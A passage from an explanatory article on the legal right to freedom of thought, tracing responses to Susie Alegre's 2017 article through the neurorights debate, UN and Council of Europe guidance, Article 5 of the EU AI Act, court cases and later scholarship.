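A health ministry could use the party's technique on people who fear vaccines. Shaheed reports the view that an influence can impair freedom of thought by undermining rational decisions, even when the result is good. Ligthart's test would probably allow this use. Ligthart suggests that technology which plays on people's weaknesses to help them stop smoking may be proportionate, because it burdens them little and benefits public health. On that reasoning, a good purpose can make an influence lawful, which removes the boldest part of Alegre's claim.

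All these tests may also be a form of balancing, which an absolute right is supposed to exclude. Ligthart concedes that weighing one side's gain against the other's loss "sits uneasily" with such a right. A partial answer is that the absolute ban on ill-treatment works in a similar way. Ligthart (2025) explains in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?* that the ban's threshold of severity depends on the effects of the treatment, the victim's age and health, and the context. Treatment that crosses the threshold cannot be justified. An absolute right can therefore have a threshold that depends on circumstances. Bublitz, whom Ligthart is answering in that paper, also favours a threshold of seriousness, although the two disagree about how broadly to define "thought". The risk is that judges will set the threshold so high that nothing reaches it.

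### The case for new rights

In *Crimes against Minds* (2014), Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a new right to mental self-determination. Alegre rejected their proposal in 2017. She saw "no need to design new rights" and feared that a new, limited right would dilute the absolute right to freedom of thought.

They first argue that the law has protected people's bodies much better than their minds. They were especially troubled by techniques that act on the brain without engaging a person's own point of view, and so "treat the other as a physical object". A general right over one's mind would cover such techniques whether or not the affected mental state counted as a thought. If someone slipped a mood-altering drug into a colleague's coffee, for instance, the colleague's lawyer would not need to prove that the resulting cheerfulness had "cogency" and "cohesion".

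In April 2017, shortly before Alegre's article appeared, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno introduced the term "neurorights" in a broader proposal. Ienca recounts in *On Neurorights* (2021) that they compared trends in technology that reads or alters brain activity with existing treaties, and concluded that existing rights were necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They built on an older definition of cognitive liberty as the freedom to control one's own consciousness. Mental privacy would cover information about the mind whether a company took it from a brain scan or inferred it from other data, so it would apply to the profiling that worries Alegre.

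Later that year, 25 researchers coordinated by Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering called in *Nature* for treaties to include neurorights. Their proposal influenced legislative reform in Chile.

Alegre replied that freedom of thought already covers this. That is at least arguable for unwanted interference, but less convincing for the positive side of cognitive liberty, the freedom to alter one's own mind. Shaheed records that some campaigners derive from this freedom a right to take psychoactive drugs, which would be surprising to find in a treaty provision on thought, conscience and religion.

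Legally, adding a qualified right takes nothing away from an absolute one. The European Convention already protects bodily integrity through both the absolute ban on ill-treatment and the qualified right to private life. Alegre's fear that a new right would dilute freedom of thought makes more sense as a prediction that judges will never apply the strict right if they can use an easier, more flexible one. The Strasbourg Court's habit of deciding freedom of thought complaints under other articles supports this prediction, but it also shows that the problem arose without any new rights.

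Bublitz has since become an unexpected supporter of this fear, writing in 2025, as Rollnert-Liern reports, that it seemed almost inconceivable that a new right would have the same unconditional force as freedom of thought, and that campaigning for one risked losing protection that already exists on paper. Nita Farahany, by contrast, wants a new right to cognitive liberty that includes the absolute right to freedom of thought alongside qualified rights to mental privacy and self-determination. If states adopted that wording faithfully, it would not dilute the absolute right, but they would have to reopen the question of what is absolute in order to negotiate it.

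### Two layers of protection

A different solution uses rights that already exist. Bublitz, Istace, and Keese and Leiser all favour some version of it, according to Ligthart. The qualified right to mental integrity protects people against a wide range of interference with their minds, and the absolute right to freedom of thought protects a small core within that range. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names the right to mental integrity, and the Strasbourg Court has found a similar right in Article 8 of the European Convention.

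This makes the burglary campaign much easier to deal with. A court could ask whether the state had done enough to regulate such targeting, and weigh the voter's interests against the party's freedom of expression. It would not have to choose between calling the campaign a violation that nothing could excuse and leaving the voter unprotected. The absolute layer would apply only if the interference were far more serious, as when a government drugs dissidents to change their politics.

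The model has drawbacks. The courts have said little about mental integrity beyond cases of mental health, and even the term is unsettled. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* uses it mainly for protecting the brain from intrusive technology. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that the right is superfluous and demands too much, since people have no general duty to avoid influencing or interpreting one another's minds. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* defends the right against them. Their objection resembles Evans's worry about advertising, but it is weaker against a qualified right than against an absolute one, because a qualified right allows harmless influence to be justified.

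Alegre could accept much of this. Mental integrity is not a new right, so the objection to new rights does not apply to it, and she called in 2017 for work on how freedom of thought intersects with privacy. She could also answer the complaint about vocabulary by treating manipulation as one kind of impermissible interference, since Ligthart agrees that some forms of it may violate the right. Her stronger objection would be that the core might be too small. Ligthart's candidates for absolute prohibition include devices that would imprint thoughts on someone's mind, "if ever available". If the core covered nothing else, the right would be as little used as it was in 2017.

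In 2024 Alegre and Aaron Shull replied to the question of where persuasion becomes manipulation by proposing further factors, which Rollnert-Liern lists. They include the scale of the practice, people's awareness and understanding of it, how long and how intensely they are exposed to it, and whether they can refuse it in practice. They also include whether its designers meant to bypass people's reason, whether it targets particular biases or weaknesses, especially by using personal data, and whether there is an imbalance of power. Alegre and Shull recommended that the Human Rights Committee adopt these factors in a new general comment. By proposing them, Alegre drops any suggestion that changing minds is manipulative in itself. None of the factors concerns the influencer's ultimate goal, so Alegre can still claim that a good cause is no excuse.

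By 2026 the debate over new rights had shifted toward Alegre's position. Rollnert-Liern finds that international organisations, and even some of the original advocates of neurorights, now prefer to extend existing rights by interpretation rather than create new ones. Examples include a 2024 report by the Neurorights Foundation and the recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO adopted in November 2025. Andorno now leans toward this view too, but points out that the Covenant's ban on coercion mentions only religion and belief, and may not cover technology that works without force or threats.

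The idea that the right is absolute is holding up less well. Rollnert-Liern proposes to keep calling it absolute, but to mean that it has supreme value and that any intervention in the mind is presumed illegitimate. A psychiatrist could rebut that presumption for a patient in danger, which solves the hardest case. But the health ministry could also try to rebut it by pointing to the lives its messages saved. Alegre invoked freedom of thought instead of privacy because, in her view, no government should be able to make that argument.

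## What the article proposed, the later books and the scholars who cite it

Alegre did not expect judges to make the right usable on their own. At the end of the 2017 article, Alegre made a series of proposals, of which six matter most:

1. States should protect people's thoughts from private companies as well as refraining from interference themselves.
2. The UN could set up a new "special procedure", an independent expert or working group, to study threats to "the autonomy of our minds".
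3. The Council of Europe should revise its guide to human rights for internet users so that it covers freedom of thought.
4. Lawyers should look for test cases in which they can argue freedom of thought alongside privacy and data protection.
5. Governments should consider creating a body to oversee technology that could interfere with people's minds, and to suggest new laws.
6. Users, developers and governments should support media that do not track what people read.

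The first proposal restates the general rule that human rights law requires states to respect people's rights, protect them against abuse by others, and take positive steps so that people can enjoy those rights. A government therefore cannot dismiss Facebook's conduct as the company's own business. Few lawyers would dispute this, but the rule gives a government little guidance until someone decides which conduct it must stop.

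The last proposal comes from Moglen, who argued that free media need free software, free hardware and free bandwidth, so that people can control the technology they use. Alegre wanted a code of media ethics with the rule "do not surveille the reader", and urged people to leave companies that monitor what they read, listen to and watch. Alegre admitted that people would need real alternatives to do this, and said governments should help socially conscious developers create them.

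### The response from international bodies

Some of what the article proposed has since happened, at least in part. In a 2024 report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Alegre and Shull describe these changes as growing recognition of the right to freedom of thought. They do not claim that the 2017 article caused any of them.

The UN report of 2021, which cites a submission from Alegre, did much of what Alegre had wanted a new special procedure to do, though Shaheed wrote it under an existing mandate on religion or belief. By 2022 Alegre had lost some faith in special procedures, whose experts are unpaid and have little power to change institutions. *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022) asked instead for a special envoy of the UN Secretary-General. The model was John Ruggie, whose appointment as special representative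 on business and human rights led to the UN's Guiding Principles on that subject.

The same paper suggests a treaty on freedom of thought. Alegre opposes new rights, but she compares the treaty to the conventions against slavery and torture, which spell out what states must do about a wrong that international law already forbids. The paper also repeats the call for an oversight body, now described as "interdisciplinary", and calls for a new general comment from the Human Rights Committee. By 2024 the general comment had become the main request. Shaheed had also recommended one, as had the UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee in a draft report on neurotechnology.

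In February 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on manipulation by algorithms. The ministers warned that personalised persuasion below the level of awareness could affect people's ability to form opinions and make independent decisions. They encouraged member states to hold public debates on the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. This recognition of the problem was useful, but governments still had to decide where that line lay, a question Alegre had left open in 2017.

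*Think Again* (2025), from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, recommends human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system, ethical oversight and stronger independent institutions. Together these might perform some of the functions of the body Alegre had in mind. But the brief leaves out military uses and surveillance, although Alegre had warned about agencies that monitor people "in the name of security". ODIHR still relies on the general comment of 1993. It asks, but does not answer, when the mind needs absolute protection and when the qualified right to privacy would be enough.

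### General Comment 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the Convention on the Rights of the Child, was more specific in General Comment 25, its March 2021 guidance on children's rights in the digital environment. General comments are authoritative but do not bind states as a treaty does.

Alegre quotes paragraph 62 in full. The Committee encourages states to "identify, define and prohibit practices that manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought and belief online. Its examples are "emotional analytics or inference", so the paragraph covers attempts to discover what a child feels as well as attempts to change it. The Committee also says states should ensure that nobody uses automated systems "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions" or to limit their opportunities. In paragraph 63, it addresses the remaining protection and says states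 should ensure that children are not penalised for their religion or beliefs.

Taken literally, the sentence about influence is much too broad. A reading app that congratulates a child on finishing a book affects the child's emotions and is meant to influence what the child does next. Teachers routinely do the same. The Committee probably did not mean to forbid such apps, but it left states to work out which practices count as manipulation. In a newspaper article on the UN's September 2024 summit, Alegre (2024) quoted the sentence about influence approvingly, without discussing this problem.

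### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of harm.

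Other parts of Article 5 deal with revealing people's thoughts and penalising people for them. An employer or school may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by their supposed political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. Nor may anyone use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban on social scoring forbids treating people worse in one setting because of a score based on personality traits inferred from data they produced in an unrelated one. It might have covered Admiral's insurance plan.

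In 2021, while the EU was preparing this law, Alegre urged it to ban AI that interferes with freedom of thought in any field, and suggested building on a German proposal for five levels of risk, with no regulation at the lowest level and a complete ban at the highest. The Act also ranks AI by risk and bans the worst uses, but its ban on manipulation is much narrower than the one Alegre wanted. It applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is likely to, whereas Alegre thinks even an unsuccessful attempt to manipulate someone can violate the right. The party that shows burglary advertisements to anxious voters would probably escape the ban, because its opponents would struggle to prove such harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

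The Act also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, which an absolute right would not allow. The legislators do not seem to have been thinking of freedom of thought, since the recital justifying the bans lists privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the rights of the child, but not freedom of thought.

Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024), in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, criticised the draft Act for focusing on vulnerable groups, since sophisticated profiling can find a weakness in almost anyone. This is a fair objection to the second ban, but less so to the first, which protects everybody.

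### Freedom of thought in court

In a podcast interview, SafeToNet Foundation's *Freedom of Thought, the Forgotten Right with Susie Alegre* (2020), Alegre contrasted the many cases on religion and free expression with the lack of attention to "what's going on inside your head". By then, Alegre had begun looking for cases that might change this. Alegre (2020) explained in *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age* that the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights, had paid for research into where lawyers could argue the right to freedom of thought in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Spain. Related work included a legal opinion on mental health websites that share data about their visitors. These websites are a promising subject for a test case because someone who looks up the symptoms of depression may be revealing a worry they have told nobody about.

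In 2019, Spain's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down a new law that gave political parties broad permission to collect data on people's political opinions for their campaigns. The national ombudsman had challenged the law about two months earlier, in March, citing Cambridge Analytica. As Alegre and Shull point out, the court accepted that "ideological freedom", the Spanish constitution's version of freedom of thought, was relevant to the case, but gave it a secondary role. The judges treated data protection as a right in itself and as a way of guaranteeing other rights, including ideological freedom, and objected that the law lacked adequate safeguards.

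In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government data for people likely to commit benefit fraud. It found a breach of the right to private life, largely because nobody could tell how the system worked or whether it had flagged them. The court did not rely on freedom of thought, but Alegre thinks that some of what it discussed under private life, such as personality and inclinations, could also come under that right.

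These cases suggest that campaigners can often win with a qualified right. Freedom of thought would make a difference only if a government could justify the intrusion on privacy with a clear law, good safeguards and a convincing purpose. Such a case would test Alegre's theory properly, but it would be the hardest to win, because the judges would know that a ruling against the government left it no way to continue. By 2024 Alegre no longer wanted to wait for such a case. She and Shull write that leaving courts to define the right piece by piece is "too slow".

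### From the article to the books

Alegre's first book on the subject, *Freedom to Think*, came out in 2022 and reached far more readers than a law review could. The *Financial Times* and *The Daily Telegraph* both chose it as a book of the year, according to Carnegie Council's introduction to a podcast with Alegre. The Freethinker (2024) lists it with McCarthy-Jones's *The Battle for Thought* (2023) as notable work in a growing field.

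Alegre's book *Freedom to Think* keeps the article's starting point, the shock of learning how easily companies could influence opinions on a massive scale, and its framework of three protections. The book's original subtitle, *The Long Struggle to Liberate Our Minds*, refers to a history that the article had no room to cover.

Alegre's view of consent became stricter. The article would have let users opt in to profiling, but in the book Alegre writes that "we cannot sell our absolute rights" and compares consenting to the loss of freedom of thought with selling oneself into slavery. Alegre and Shull try to combine the two positions. They argue that free and informed consent can mean there is no interference, but that it stops mattering once a practice "clearly crosses the threshold in all, or most, circumstances". This could allow a paralysed patient to agree to a brain implant in order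 to type. However, consent cannot help decide the hardest cases until someone defines the threshold in another way.

Alegre also became more definite that failed attempts to get inside people's minds are unlawful. The article had only suggested that they might be, but in 2022 Alegre wrote that such attempts "do not need to be successful to violate the right". Alegre still cited no court for this, but in 2021 had mentioned a helpful precedent, which is that many countries and the EU banned subliminal advertising on television when it first looked possible, without waiting to find out whether it worked. The bans show that legislators can act early, as the precautionary principle recommends, but not that a failed advertisement violates anyone's human rights.

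Alegre's precautionary argument became more careful. In 2017 she placed any technology with "the capacity to interfere" with freedom of thought within the definition of morally unacceptable harm. That wording is broad enough to include the printing press. In 2022 she applied the argument to technology "designed to interfere" and claimed only that it could lead to such harm. She added that the problem is often a technology's purpose rather than the technology itself. This is an improvement, although a company can harm people's thinking with a product that wasn't designed to do so.

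The article left vague where thought ends and expression begins, but by 2021 Alegre had a better answer. She drew on a UN report on artistic freedom, which treats unfinished work as protected opinion until the artist shares it. On this view, a private note or a trace left online can still belong to the inner sphere, because its author has not decided to share it. This is close to McCarthy-Jones's proposal on searches and diaries.

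The other question is what it means to penalise a thought. Alegre, writing about software that predicts reoffending, distinguished between judging people by their past behaviour and by an inference about their inner state. Probably only the second would breach the right. The distinction helps with simple cases, such as a score based on previous convictions. It is harder to apply to Admiral, which planned to infer character from behaviour, but it does show what was objectionable about the plan. In *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age* (2021), a policy brief with the same title as the earlier post on litigation, Alegre presented the right as a guide for inventors too. She argued that lawmakers should create incentives for technology that supports free thought, as well as forbid technology that threatens it.

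Alegre later dropped the article's boldest claim, which was about any technology designed to manipulate people. The CIGI papers of 2022 and 2024 do not mention the Nudge Unit, one of the article's targets. In 2017 Alegre treated any established interference as unlawful, but she and Shull later say explicitly that not every interference with a person's thinking violates the right to freedom of thought. They also say that free thought depends on other people being free to speak.

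They also overstate the right by calling freedom of thought a *jus cogens* norm, one of the few rules of international law that no state may depart from, even by treaty. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission published a list of such norms that includes the bans on torture and slavery but not freedom of thought. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission does not prove them wrong. But the only authority they cite is Alegre's book, and a right can be absolute under a treaty without being *jus cogens*.

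Alegre's second book, *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024), is about being human in the age of AI and draws on the article much less directly. According to the biographical note in the 2024 report, *Freedom to Think* explores freedom of thought "in depth", while the newer book has "touched on" it.

### How scholars use the article

Many scholars who cite the article do so briefly. Ligthart and colleagues list it in their first footnote among six works, two of them by Alegre, that show renewed academic interest in the right to freedom of thought. They also cite Alegre for a broad reading of "thought", but discuss the narrower readings in much more detail.

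Benziger cites the article on the lack of case law, which is fair. But Benziger also remarks that *Salonen* seems to have been overlooked, although Alegre discusses that decision in the main text. Alegre missed an important predecessor, a 25-page paper from 2014 in which Bublitz called for the "renaissance" of freedom of thought as a forgotten right. The article's footnote on earlier scholarship mentions only the paper that Bublitz wrote with Merkel. Alegre and Shull later credited Bublitz with the phrase "the forgotten right".

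Other scholars take the three protections from the article. Yildirim-Vranckaert calls them "Alegre's interpretation of Vermeulen's definition", which is accurate because Alegre popularised the list but did not invent it. McCarthy-Jones credits the list to Vermeulen and cites Alegre in support of the precautionary principle.

Yildirim-Vranckaert starts from the list to ask whether the people who drafted the treaties meant to forbid manipulation, a question Alegre did not pursue. The evidence mostly suggests that they did not. Alegre quotes René Cassin, the French delegate who helped draft the Universal Declaration, as calling freedom of thought "the basis and origin of all other rights". Cassin said this in 1948, after Lebanon had proposed a text that omitted the word "thought". The Soviet delegate objected that science deserved the same protection as religion, and Cassin agreed. He described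 the opposite of inner freedom as an obligation to profess a belief one does not hold, which a tailored advertisement does not impose.

Yildirim-Vranckaert concludes that the right to freedom of thought gives people little protection in practice, and Alegre would agree. Yildirim-Vranckaert also concludes that the drafting records do not settle how the right applies to modern manipulation. Alegre could reply that courts interpret the European Convention in the light of present conditions. Yildirim-Vranckaert is less reliable on *Salonen*, stating in a footnote that the parents' wish fell outside freedom of thought, although the Commission had accepted it as a thought.

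Ligthart's 2025 paper is unusual in responding to the article's argument, objecting to its use of the word "manipulation". The paper matters more for the article's reputation than another footnote citing the article on the lack of case law would.
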